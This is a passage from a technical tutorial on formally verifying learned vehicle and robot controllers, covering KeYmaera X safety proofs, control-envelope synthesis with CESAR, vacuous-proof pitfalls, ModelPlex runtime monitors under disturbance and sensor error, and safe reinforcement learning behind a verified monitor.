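This grows with t, so it is largest when t = T, the end of the longest possible cycle. At that point it equals the left side of the guard, and the controller accelerates only if this value is at most e. The invariant therefore holds throughout the cycle.

The invariant holds before the first cycle, and any cycle that starts with the invariant true also ends with it true. By induction, the invariant holds after every cycle, and therefore so does `Safe`. A vehicle that runs for a year goes through about 63 million half-second cycles, but the proof is no longer than it would be for one minute.

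An engineer can find a wrong guard by attempting the same proof. Suppose the guard lets the vehicle accelerate whenever it could stop from its current speed, which was the mistake in the earlier Simplex example. The proof then fails at the step showing that the invariant still holds after one cycle, and a speed of 10 m/s with 15 m of road left is a counterexample.

KeYmaera X breaks the middle claim down by fixed rules. To prove `[α ∪ β]P`, it proves `[α]P` and `[β]P` separately. It turns `[?Q]P` into `Q → P`, replaces an assigned variable by its new value, and replaces a solvable differential equation by a statement about its solution at all times t. The result is a formula of real arithmetic, which an algorithm called quantifier elimination can decide. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) point out in *CESAR* that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, which in practice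 limits how complicated a model can be.

### Letting the policy choose any acceleration

A learned policy usually chooses from a continuous range of accelerations, and a ride with only full acceleration or full braking would be uncomfortable. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a guard for any acceleration a between −B and A. In most cases it is the earlier guard with the chosen acceleration a in place of the maximum A. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, holding a constant speed then requires 15 m of free road. With 14 m, the policy has to brake, but only gently, at 0.91 m/s².

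The formula fails if the vehicle would stop before the cycle ends. For example, a vehicle moving at 1 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops after a quarter of a second, having covered 12.5 cm. The formula treats the motion as continuing for the full half second, with the vehicle rolling backwards, and gives only 10 cm. Mitsch and colleagues use a separate distance for this case, v²/(2|a|), which gives the correct 12.5 cm.

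### Differential equations without a closed solution

The braking proof used a formula for the vehicle's position after t seconds. Many differential equations have no such formula, or only one with functions that quantifier elimination cannot handle. For example, if air drag adds a deceleration of cv², braking follows `v' = −B − cv²`, and the solution contains a tangent function.

A differential invariant gets around this. It is a formula that stays true for as long as the differential equation runs, and the prover establishes it from rates of change, without a solution. To show that a quantity stays at or below e, it is enough that it starts there and never increases. For the vehicle the quantity is x + v²/2B, and under braking with drag its rate of change is

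`x' + v·v'/B = v + v(−B − cv²)/B = −cv³/B`

The speed v is never negative, so this rate is never positive. Braking with drag therefore preserves the loop invariant, and we can prove this without calculating the vehicle's position over time.

The proof for acceleration takes two steps. Drag only slows the vehicle, so the prover first shows that the speed after t seconds is at most v₀ + At, where v₀ is the speed at the start of the cycle. It then uses this bound to show that the vehicle covers at most v₀t + At²/2. The guard from the model without drag is therefore still safe, though slightly conservative.

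Software can often help find the differential invariants. Kabra and colleagues used Pegasus, a tool that searches for them automatically, and it found a usable one for a parachutist in free fall.

### A ground robot among moving obstacles

The model of a vehicle on a straight road leaves out steering and other traffic. Mitsch and colleagues included both in their model of a robot that drives forwards along circular arcs. They based it on the dynamic window algorithm, a common obstacle-avoidance method in which the robot considers only speeds and curves that it can reach within a short time and that let it stop before the nearest obstacle. They did the proofs in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

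The controller in the model has three options. It can always brake on its current curve. If the robot stands still, it can stay where it is. Otherwise it can choose a new curve and accelerate if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The model picks an arbitrary point as the obstacle and tests the distance to it, rather than searching for the nearest one. The proof covers every possible choice of point, including the nearest obstacle.

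For obstacles that stand still, the distance is

`v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)`

This is the vehicle's guard with the terms in a different order, and it again gives 17.35 m for the example numbers. The robot may drive a curve, but its distance from its starting point can never exceed the length of its path, so a straight line is the worst case. The proof uses differential invariants instead of sines and cosines. One invariant is that the robot's direction (d₁, d₂) always has length one. When the robot turns at the rate ω, the direction changes by `d₁' = −ωd₂` and `d₂' = ωd₁`, so the rate of change of d₁² + d₂² is −2ωd₁d₂ + 2ωd₁d₂ = 0.

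Mitsch and colleagues proved four versions of safety, because when obstacles move, someone has to decide what the robot should be responsible for. The distances below come from their formulas, for the example vehicle travelling at 10 m/s near people who move at up to 2 m/s, need half a second to react and then slow down at 2 m/s².

| Safety notion | What the robot guarantees | Assumptions about obstacles | Distance needed to accelerate |
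|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits an obstacle | They never move | 17.35 m |
| Passive | It never collides while it is moving | They have a known top speed | 22.75 m |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves others enough room to stop | They also have a known reaction time and minimum braking power | 24.75 m |
| Passive orientation | It never collides with anything it could see, and can stop within the area it sees | Those it cannot see keep out of its way | 22.75 m to anything visible, and at least 17.35 m of visible path |

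The extra 5.4 m for passive safety is the distance a person can walk towards the vehicle in the 2.7 seconds it needs to accelerate for one cycle and then stop. The only assumption about people is that they stay below the top speed, so they may turn, stop or walk straight at the robot at any time. A cyclist at 6 m/s would break this assumption, and the proof would no longer apply.

A robot that stops in the middle of a busy junction still satisfies passive safety, because any later collision happens while the robot is standing still. Passive friendly safety therefore adds a diamond formula, `⟨obstacle⟩`, to the safety condition. The formula requires that whenever the robot has stopped, the obstacle has at least one way to stop without hitting it. If the obstacle could have stopped but didn't, the collision is not the robot's fault.

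Mitsch and colleagues also proved safety for versions of the model with imperfect sensors and brakes. A position error of up to one metre adds one metre to the required distance. If the road is slippery and the brakes may deliver only 80% of their nominal power, the 17.35 m required in the static case grows to about 20.4 m. Both versions require a limit on the error that is fixed before the robot runs. Models whose parameters the robot measures as it drives require additional techniques.

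### Where control envelopes come from

Someone has to propose an envelope before the prover can check it. For the vehicle and the ground robot, people did this by hand, working out the worst case and adding up distances. That works when the worst case is obvious. According to Kabra and colleagues, most initial designs are wrong, and engineers have to repair them before a proof succeeds. They say engineers are good at listing the possible actions and writing down the physics, but find it much harder to determine the exact conditions under which each action is safe.

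Loop invariants can also come from control theory. The vehicle's barrier condition, d − v²/2B ≥ 0, is the loop invariant in different notation. An engineer who already has a barrier function can therefore give it to the prover as a candidate invariant.

Even a trained network can supply a first draft of the envelope. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch sketches a procedure in which a tool summarises what the network does in different regions of its input, and the summary serves as the envelope. The theorem prover then checks that the regions cover all inputs and that the actions in each are safe. Where the proof fails, engineers can retrain the network or add a fallback for that region.

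#### Automatic synthesis with CESAR

For a common type of model, CESAR (Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements) automates the hard part, which is finding the invariant and the guard for each action. The user writes down the actions, the differential equations, the basic assumptions and the safety condition.

It treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. In each cycle, the controller picks an action and the environment decides how long the cycle lasts, up to T. The controller wins if it stays safe forever, and the best possible invariant describes all the states from which it can win. The guard for an action is then `[action; Plant] Inv`, which allows the action if the invariant still holds afterwards, however long the cycle lasts. For the vehicle, this formula gives the guard derived above.

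Because the game goes on forever, CESAR cannot calculate the winning states directly. It starts with an easier game in which the controller must choose one action and keep to it. For the vehicle, that action is braking, and solving the equation for braking over unlimited time gives the condition x + v²/2B ≤ e.

Some robots cannot stay safe with a single action. In one test problem, a robot in an L-shaped corridor moves at constant speed and can go only left or down. In the upper arm, either action alone eventually leads to a wall, so the robot has to go left until it reaches the vertical arm and then turn down. CESAR therefore lets the fallback switch actions once, then twice, and so on. One switch makes the upper arm safe, apart from a dead end beyond the turning, but only if the robot covers less than the width of the corridor in one cycle. Otherwise it might pass the turning between two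 decisions. A second switch makes no more of the corridor safe, so CESAR can stop adding switches.

A safe envelope can still forbid more than necessary, so Kabra and colleagues also give a way to prove that no safe envelope is more permissive. For the vehicle, they compare a copy that always brakes with one that can take any actions. If the braking copy is never closer to the line, then braking is always the safest choice, and no other actions can keep the vehicle safe from a state where braking fails.

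CESAR found safe envelopes for all eight test problems, in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every one. The envelopes for six problems were optimal. The other two problems, the parachutist and a robot driving curves, had differential equations without a usable solution, so CESAR had to approximate. The synthesis was automatic, but the researchers tested optimality by hand.

#### Synthesis for hybrid games

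CESAR works only for a controller that runs at regular intervals and has one safety condition to maintain. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) removed these restrictions in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* with a method that accepts any game in differential game logic, an extension of dL in which two players make the choices. The environment can be an opponent, such as a car ahead that may brake suddenly, and the goal can include reaching a place as well as avoiding one.

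The method gives every part of the game a formula describing states from which the controller can still win the rest. At each decision, the controller may take any option that leads to a state satisfying the formula for the next part. The program calculates the formulas backwards from the goal. For a loop, it tries a candidate invariant, works through the loop body, and then checks whether the candidate is in fact an invariant.

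It solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds. In one of them, a vehicle has to keep changing direction forever, which CESAR cannot handle because it allows only finitely many switches. On CESAR's eight problems, it took about as long as CESAR.

It did worse on 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a safe area without hitting obstacles. It solved 17 and timed out after 20 minutes on the other eight, while the existing tool NYCS solved all 25. But NYCS works only with concrete numbers. The synthesised envelopes for the train and similar models hold for every permitted value of A, B and T, whereas NYCS would need a separate run for each combination.

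### When a proof is worthless

A theorem prover can accept a safety claim from which an engineer learns nothing about the robot, usually because the model has no runs in the situations that matter. A box formula is true if its property holds after every run, so if there are no runs, the formula is vacuously true, whatever the property.

#### Contradictory assumptions

The simplest case is an `Init` that no state satisfies. Suppose one engineer enters the vehicle's braking as B > 0 and another, who thinks of it as a negative acceleration, adds B < 0. No state satisfies both, so the implication `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` is true even if `Safe` is replaced by 1 = 2. In a model with dozens of assumptions, such a conflict may be much harder to spot.

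Finding one state that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they are consistent. For the vehicle, the values A = 2, B = 5, T = 0.5, x = 0, v = 10 and e = 20 satisfy them. The state should be realistic, because assumptions that hold only when the robot is parked are consistent but of little use.

#### A controller that blocks

A more dangerous mistake is a controller that runs out of permitted actions. Suppose someone deletes the braking option from the vehicle's model:

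`Ctrl ≡ ?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A`

The safety claim can still be proved. At 10 m/s with 15 m of road the test fails, so the model discards the run and contains no later state in which the vehicle crosses the line. But the real vehicle continues at 10 m/s with no instruction to brake.

To exclude this, Kabra and colleagues make it part of the definition of a solution that some action is always available. In every state that satisfies the invariant, at least one guard must be true:

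`Inv → G₁ ∨ G₂ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ`

The original vehicle passes trivially because the guard for braking is always true. The version without brakes fails at 10 m/s with 15 m of road. Since the invariant holds at the start of every cycle, proving this formula once guarantees an available action in each one. If the policy may choose any acceleration between −B and A, at least one value must pass the guard, and −B always does. CESAR must check the obligation separately whenever it uses an approximation.

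The same problem arises in games. Kabra and colleagues describe an envelope that forbids every losing move but at one point also forbids the winning move, leaving the controller stuck. Their method therefore requires that whenever the formula at a decision is true, the formula for at least one of the options is also true.

#### A plant that cannot move

The controller needs an available action, and the plant must then be able to run for more than zero seconds. The vehicle's model has a small gap here. When the vehicle has stopped at the line, it may not accelerate, so the controller chooses `a := −B`. The speed would immediately become negative, which the constraint `v ≥ 0` forbids, so the plant can run only for zero seconds and time in the model cannot advance.

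This does not make a parked vehicle unsafe, but the same gap in another model could hide a collision. One way to find such a gap is to try to prove `Inv → ⟨Ctrl; Plant⟩ t > 0`, which means that some time can pass from every state in the invariant. For the vehicle, the proof fails at v = 0. Adding the option `?(v = 0); a := 0`, which Mitsch and colleagues gave their robot, fixes the model by letting the vehicle stand still.

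Time can also stall, less obviously, in one of the 2025 game models, where the controller decides when to interrupt the train's motion. It could "win" by interrupting after half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so that a full second never passes. Kabra and colleagues prevent this by requiring the clock to reach at least one second before each round ends.

#### An envelope too tight to use

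An envelope can pass all of these tests and still be useless. For example, if the envelope only lets the vehicle's controller brake or stand still, the controller always has an action, time passes and the safety proof is correct. An even more trivial solution to the synthesis problem is an invariant that no state satisfies.

One way to test a safety model is to put in numbers and see whether the robot could still do its job. Mitsch and colleagues did this for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² with a control cycle of 0.05 s. In a corridor with 1.25 m of clearance, it can drive at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, and 0.77 m/s if obstacles may move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, these limits fall to 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. Driving through doorways at 0.12 m/s is safe, but the owner of a delivery robot would probably want a model that allows higher speeds.

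Sometimes the guard reserves more space than the robot needs because of a shortcut in the proof. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot driving at 4 m/s, with a one-second cycle, around a circle 2 m in circumference. The robot never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, yet the guard reserves at least the 4 m it drives. They therefore proved a second guard safe, based on the obstacle's distance from the circle, and let the robot use whichever guard is less restrictive.

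A proof of optimality shows that, for the given model, any additional freedom would be unsafe. Where that is too difficult, engineers can instead prove that the robot is able to reach a goal. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot can reach a waypoint on a straight path and stop there, provided the area around the waypoint is long enough for the robot to drive for one control cycle at its approach speed and then brake. For the example vehicle approaching at 2 m/s, the area must be at least 1.4 m long.

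Such a proof uses the diamond modality, so it shows only that at least one run succeeds, and a policy might never choose that run. If other objects are moving, success may also depend on how they move. At an intersection, for example, the model assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, since it could otherwise stop in the middle and block the robot forever. For the waypoint, Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger version with a deadline, in which every run arrives in time. To do so, they had to remove the robot's option to brake or wait at any time, which leaves a learning program much less to decide.

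## Deriving the monitor condition from the proof

The safety proof for the braking vehicle covers every run of the model, but the model does not include the neural network or the real vehicle. Extending the proof to them requires a runtime monitor. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) considers two obvious conditions for the monitor to check, and both raise the alarm too late. A monitor that checks `Safe` raises it only after the vehicle has crossed the line. Checking the loop invariant gives an earlier alarm, but by then the invariant is already false, so braking is no longer guaranteed to work.

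ModelPlex instead derives a condition that compares the states before and after a step. The condition is true only if the model could have made the same step, in which case the offline proof covers it.

### From runs of the model to arithmetic

Write x, v, a and t for the values before a step, and x⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ for the values after it. Some run of the model α leads from the old state to the new one if this formula is true:

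`⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

The shorthand is `⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)`. The formula uses a diamond because a single run of the model is enough to explain the step. Mitsch and Platzer prove that it is true exactly when the model can get from the old state to the new one, provided that everything the model leaves unchanged has the same value in both. The safety proof uses a box to show that every state the model can reach is safe, so if the model can reach the new state, that state is safe.

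A vehicle's computer cannot easily evaluate this formula, because α still contains choices, a loop and a differential equation. ModelPlex removes them one at a time with the proof rules of dL.

| Part of the program | Formula before | Formula after |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | `⟨α*⟩P` | `⟨α⟩P`, a single cycle |
| Sequence | `⟨α; β⟩P` | `⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P` |
| Choice | `⟨α ∪ β⟩P` | `⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P` |
| Test | `⟨?Q⟩P` | `Q ∧ P` |
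| Assignment | `⟨x := e⟩P` | P with e in place of x |
| Arbitrary value | `⟨x := *⟩P` | `∃x P` |
| Differential equation | `⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩P` | For some duration r ≥ 0, Q holds along the solution up to r, and P holds at r |

The last two rules introduce quantifiers ("there is an x such that"). Most are easy to remove because the formula also contains an equation that fixes the variable. For example, if the formula requires some acceleration a with a = a⁺, ModelPlex can replace a with a⁺. Quantifier elimination removes the rest.

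The result is plain arithmetic, but nobody can prove it in advance because it is true for some values of x⁺ and false for others. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s could be 5 m further on after half a second, but could not be 1 km further on. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) describes the monitor as finishing this proof at runtime by putting in measured values for both states, and each successful check completes the proof for one step.

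### The controller monitor

The controller monitor checks a proposed action before the vehicle moves, so its derivation can leave out the motion. A differential equation may run for zero seconds if its constraint holds at the start, and ModelPlex therefore replaces the equation with that constraint. The clock reset `t := 0` counts as part of the controller here. With the option to stand still included, and `Guard` short for `x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e`, the starting formula is

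`⟨((a := −B) ∪ (?Guard; a := A) ∪ (?(v = 0); a := 0)); t := 0⟩ (a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0)`

The derivation takes four steps:

1. The sequence and assignment rules put 0 in place of t, which gives t⁺ = 0 and 0 ≤ T. The model assumes that T is positive, so 0 ≤ T can go.
2. The choice rule splits the controller into three alternatives joined by "or".
3. The test rule turns `Guard` and v = 0 into ordinary conditions.
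4. The assignment rule replaces a = a⁺ with a⁺ = −B, a⁺ = A or a⁺ = 0.

This leaves the controller monitor in full:

`(a⁺ = −B ∨ (x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e ∧ a⁺ = A) ∨ (v = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0)) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ v ≥ 0`

Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² while the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. With 15 m of free road, the guard becomes 17.35 ≤ 15, which is false. The other two alternatives are also false, because the proposal is not full braking and the vehicle is not standing still, so the fallback brakes the vehicle. With 18 m of free road, the guard becomes 17.35 ≤ 18, so the monitor accepts the proposal. The monitor would accept full braking at either distance.

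The monitor would reject a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² even with a kilometre of road, because this model contains only three actions. A policy that can output any acceleration needs the more general model described earlier, in which the controller picks an arbitrary value and then tests it. The derivation is the same, except that a⁺ replaces A in the guard. With 16 m of road, the resulting monitor accepts accelerations up to 0.87 m/s².

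*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) lists three uses for the finished formula. It can be used to overrule an unsafe action, to restrict a network to actions that satisfy it, or as the specification for verifying the network itself before deployment.

The monitor also helps with debugging. Strauss and Mitsch simulated a car that follows another under a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the rear car accelerated for one step too many, and braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The alarm also showed which condition had failed, and therefore which part of the model the controller had violated. If a simulation of an unverified model ends in a crash without an earlier alarm, the fault lies in the model.

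### The model monitor

The model monitor checks, after the step, whether the vehicle moved as the plant allows. Its derivation keeps the differential equation and uses the solution, v + at for the speed and x + vt + at²/2 for the position. The clock starts at zero, so the duration of the motion must be t⁺. With `Choice` for the bracketed part of the controller monitor, the result is

`Choice ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T ∧ v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺t⁺²/2 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0`

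Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make when writing such a formula by hand. One is to require t⁺ = 0 because the program contains `t := 0`, although the clock has been running since that assignment. The other is to check v ≥ 0 only once, although the constraint has to hold throughout the motion. For the vehicle, checking it at the start and the end is enough because the speed changes at a constant rate.

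Half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s² takes the vehicle from 10 to 11 m/s. If the measured speed is 11.3 m/s, or even 11.0001 m/s, the monitor rejects the step. No real vehicle could satisfy these equations for long. Mitsch and Platzer note that monitors for exact models fall back to the safe action rather often. A usable model therefore needs tolerances.

The tolerances have to be chosen with care, because a deviation of just 0.3 m/s can make a vehicle overrun the line. A vehicle that reaches 11.3 m/s in half a second has accelerated at 2.6 m/s² and covered 5.325 m. If it started with 18 m of road, it has 12.675 m left but needs 12.769 m to stop, so it will cross the line by 9 cm even though the controller monitor correctly accepted the action. With 100 m of road, the same deviation would be harmless.

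Mitsch and Platzer simulated both monitors on a water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that ran every two seconds. At four seconds the controller chose too strong an inflow, and the controller monitor rejected it before the valve moved. Between 12 and 14 seconds, water flowed in slightly faster than commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the command was fine. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the deviation was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

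### What the correctness theorem guarantees

The main theorem about ModelPlex assumes that the safety claim `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` has a proof, that the robot starts in a state where `Init` is true, and that every pair of consecutive measured states satisfies the model monitor. Under these assumptions, `Safe` and the loop invariant are true in every measured state, however many steps the robot has taken.

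If a pair of states passes the monitor, a run of the model connects them. The model may repeat its cycle any number of times, so these runs can be joined end to end into a single run from the starting state. The offline proof covers all such runs, so the last state is safe.

A second theorem covers the controller monitor. If the invariant is true now and the proposed action passes this monitor, the model allows that action, and the invariant stays true for the next cycle as long as the vehicle moves as the plant describes. The controller monitor therefore depends on the model monitor, which provides the evidence that the invariant is true now.

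The main theorem also requires the quantities that the model treats as constant to stay constant. If somebody moves the obstacle, e changes and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can have the monitor check that such a quantity hasn't changed, here with the condition e⁺ = e. Quantities unrelated to safety may change freely. The theorem covers only the moments when the robot takes measurements. To guarantee anything about the time between measurements, engineers need a bound on how far the real motion can depart from the model.

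### Exact and conservative monitors

A monitor is exact if its formula is equivalent to `⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺)`, so that it accepts precisely the steps the model can make. It is conservative if its formula only implies the diamond formula. A conservative monitor rejects every step the model cannot make, but may also reject steps the model can make. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call these incorrect rejections false alarms and trace them to proof steps that are not equivalences.

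The rule for repetition is such a step. It replaces any number of cycles with one, which is fine as long as the monitor runs in every cycle. If the monitor misses a reading and then compares two states 0.9 seconds apart, it rejects the movement because no single cycle lasts that long, even though the model allows that movement over two cycles.

An exact monitor can also interrupt a vehicle that is in no danger. At 11.3 m/s with 100 m of road, it correctly flags the speed as one the model cannot produce. The model is narrower than safety requires, so a better derivation won't prevent such interruptions. Engineers have to widen the model and prove it safe again.

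### Why the check is cheap

The controller monitor for the braking vehicle contains 26 operations: 13 arithmetic operations, seven comparisons and six uses of "and" or "or". The guard accounts for 12 of the arithmetic operations and one comparison. The monitor is a formula that a processor works through once, so evaluation time is roughly proportional to the formula's length.

Quantifier elimination takes far more computation because it has to handle all possible values at once. Its worst case is doubly exponential, and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ exceeds four billion at n = 5 and 10¹⁹ at n = 6. ModelPlex needs quantifier elimination only during the derivation, so if it takes an hour, that delay occurs once and doesn't affect the vehicle's control cycle.

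Computers round decimal numbers, which could make a close comparison come out wrong. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a lower and an upper bound. The monitor accepts a comparison such as 17.35 ≤ e only if the upper bound of the left side is no greater than the lower bound of the right. With exactly 17.35 m of road, it may reject an acceleration that is just allowed, so rounding makes the monitor slightly more conservative but never unsafe. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs from the monitor formula to the program that runs on the robot.

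### Monitor sizes and proof effort

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the water tank and for several systems that one or both of them had helped to prove safe in earlier work. They used two provers, the older KeYmaera and the then new KeYmaera X, and counted the arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each formula. These are the results for controller monitors:

| System | Operators, KeYmaera | Operators, KeYmaera X | Proof steps, KeYmaera X |
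|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 157 |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 759 |
| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 6,425 |
| Speed limit control | 2,452 | 163 | 7,312 |

KeYmaera X carried out all of these steps automatically. A monitor for the European train control system, derived only in KeYmaera, had 153 operators.

The difference is large for speed limit control because the older prover splits a proof into many branches and repeats similar conditions in each. Mitsch and Platzer simplified the result with Mathematica, which does not prove its simplifications, so they had to check the simplified formula again. For speed limit control, this check took 226,543 steps. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place and keeps a proof of every change, so it needs no second check.

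Model monitors can be much larger. In KeYmaera, the one for cruise control had 1,111 operators and the one for speed limit control had 19,850. A processor doing a billion operations per second would still evaluate the larger one in about 20 microseconds. In 2016, KeYmaera X could not yet derive model monitors for all of these systems, and its monitor for the water tank had 58 operators, compared with 32 in the older KeYmaera.

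Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always derive the monitors if the controller and plant contain no further loops, the differential equations have usable solutions, and any disturbance is a constant amount added to the rate of change. The braking vehicle model meets these conditions.

### Allowing for disturbance

The simplest way to tolerate wind or wheel slip is to include it in the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, let the controller choose an acceleration a, after which the plant uses some other value within a distance D of it. No sensor reports this second value, so the monitor only requires that a suitable one exists. Eliminating the quantifier changes the equations of motion to

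`|v⁺ − v − a⁺t⁺| ≤ Dt⁺ ∧ x⁺ = x + (v + v⁺)t⁺/2`

With D = 0.5 m/s², the monitor accepts any speed between 10.75 and 11.25 m/s after the half second of acceleration, and still rejects 11.3 m/s. The distance travelled must exactly equal the average of the starting and ending speeds multiplied by the elapsed time, because this model keeps the disturbance constant within a cycle. A gust that pushes the vehicle forward early in the cycle and back later would cause a false alarm.

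The safety proof has to allow for the disturbance too. The vehicle might now accelerate at 2.5 m/s² and brake at only 4.5 m/s², so the road it needs ahead before accelerating from 10 m/s grows from 17.35 m to about 19.4 m. Increasing the monitor's tolerance therefore reduces false alarms but makes the vehicle more cautious.

A prediction monitor, the third kind that ModelPlex can derive, leaves the original proof unchanged. In addition to the controller monitor's conditions, it requires the loop invariant to survive the next cycle under every disturbance up to a given bound:

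`⟨Ctrl⟩(a = a⁺ ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ [disturbed Plant] Inv)`

For an accelerating vehicle, this means using a⁺ + D in the guard. At 10 m/s with 18 m of road and D = 0.5 m/s², the distance is 17.97 m, so the monitor accepts the acceleration. With D = 0.6 m/s², the distance is 18.09 m, so the monitor rejects the acceleration, which would have prevented the 9 cm overshoot described above.

The prediction covers only one cycle. The invariant it protects assumes that the vehicle can brake at the full 5 m/s² afterwards, so if the brakes may also fall short, the proof has to include the disturbance. Either way, somebody has to supply a bound on the disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real motion may depart arbitrarily far from the model.

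### Differential equations without a usable solution

Deriving the model monitor relied on formulas for speed and position. A model with air drag has no usable formulas, so Mitsch and Platzer (2018) build the monitor from the differential invariants in the safety proof. They replace the differential equation with a program that may jump to any state that the differential invariants and the plant's constraints allow.

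For the vehicle with drag, the proof used upper bounds on the speed and the distance. The two equations in the monitor therefore become inequalities:

`v⁺ ≤ v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ x⁺ ≤ x + vt⁺ + a⁺t⁺²/2`

A vehicle slowed by drag to 10.9 m/s passes, while one at 11.3 m/s does not. This monitor now checks only that the vehicle stayed within the region on which the safety proof relies, not that it followed the differential equation. Mitsch and Platzer prove that staying within this region preserves the loop invariant. The inequalities also prevent many false alarms, since they accept any shortfall in speed or distance.

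The same idea applies to two aircraft, one of which can fly in a circle to avoid the other. The exact motion involves sines and cosines of a changing angle. The monitor checks that a certain combination of position and heading has not changed. It does not need to calculate the path, because the safety proof depends only on that combination.

### Sensors with bounded error

So far, the monitors have treated measured values as true values. Suppose instead that the speed sensor may be wrong by up to Δ = 0.2 m/s in either direction. The monitor then has to decide whether some true speed close to the first reading could lead, according to the model, to a true speed close to the second:

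`∃v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ] ⟨α⟩(∃v⁺ (v̂ = v̂⁺ ∧ …))`

Here v̂ is a reading, the dots stand for the other measured variables, and α ends by taking a new reading. If the first reading is 10 m/s, the true speed lies between 9.8 and 10.2 m/s. After half a second of acceleration it lies between 10.8 and 11.2 m/s, so the next reading can be from 10.6 to 11.4 m/s. A reading of 11.3 m/s is now plausible based on speed alone.

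The monitor checks only that at least one possible true speed fits, but the controller must be safe for all of them. At a reading of 10 m/s, the guard must also hold for a true speed of 10.2 m/s, which raises the required length of road to at least 17.89 m. The offline proof must also show that every true speed compatible with the next reading satisfies the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer show that, given such a proof, the invariant remains true as long as the monitor accepts each pair of readings.

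Comparing only two readings at a time lets small errors accumulate. In the aircraft example, the other aircraft flies at a constant but imperfectly known speed. Suppose the sensor error is at most 0.1 and three readings are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. Consecutive readings differ by less than 0.2, so both pairs pass. Yet no constant speed is consistent with all three, because the first reading implies a speed of at most 0.65 and the third a speed of at least 0.75.

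To detect such drift, the monitor can keep a running range of the true values that fit every reading so far. After the first reading the range is 0.45 to 0.65, and after the second it shrinks to 0.60 to 0.65. No value in this range fits the third reading, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor only has to store the two ends of the range, not the old readings. For a quantity that changes, such as the braking vehicle's speed, it shifts the range by the change the model predicts before checking each new reading.

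Unknown true values leave more quantifiers to eliminate, and a large model can have more than the solver can handle. Mitsch and Platzer reduce the work by splitting the formula wherever the controller has alternatives and moving every condition that does not mention the unknown value outside the quantifier. In their simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly, including steps with disturbed actuators. With imperfect sensors, the guarantee holds only if the error never exceeds Δ, so a sensor that can fail outright needs separate fault detection.

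## Training a controller behind the monitor

The controller monitor accepts or rejects each proposed acceleration. During training, engineers build this check into the learning loop so that the policy only tries actions the offline proof covers. Fulton and Platzer introduced one such method, Justified Speculative Control, in 2018.

### The learning loop

The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The engineer supplies the two monitors, and the algorithm supplies a rule for choosing actions and a rule for learning from the results. Each control cycle has five steps:

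1. Use the model monitor to check that the last movement fits the plant.
2. Test every possible action with the controller monitor and keep those that pass.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of the remaining actions.
4. Carry out the action and observe the new state and the reward.
5. Update the policy from what happened.

The check in step 1 can fail only if the model is wrong, in which case the program can try unverified actions. Before the first cycle there is no movement to check, so the program starts with a "do nothing" action that always passes. The published pseudocode keeps using this initial action in later checks, but the formal definition uses the action from the previous cycle, and an implementation has to do the same.

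For the braking vehicle at 10 m/s with 15 m of free road, step 2 leaves braking as the only action on the list. Early in training the algorithm may choose at random, but every action on its list is safe.

### Why even the first random step is safe

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the program visits during training is safe, under these assumptions:

- The safety claim `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` has a proof.
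- Training starts in a state where `Init` is true.
- The model is accurate, meaning that whenever `Ctrl` allows an action, the real movement that follows is one that `Plant` allows.
- The program observes the whole state without error.
- In every state, at least one action passes the controller monitor.

The theorem holds without the last assumption, but only because the learning process stops when it has no actions left, whereas a real vehicle would keep moving.

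The proof is by induction over control cycles, using the loop invariant from the safety proof. This invariant holds at the start and implies `Safe`. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some cycle. The model is accurate by assumption, so the last movement passed the model monitor and the program chose its action from the filtered list. `Ctrl` therefore allows that action, and because the model is accurate, `Plant` allows the movement that follows. The cycle is then a run of `Ctrl; Plant`, which preserves the invariant.

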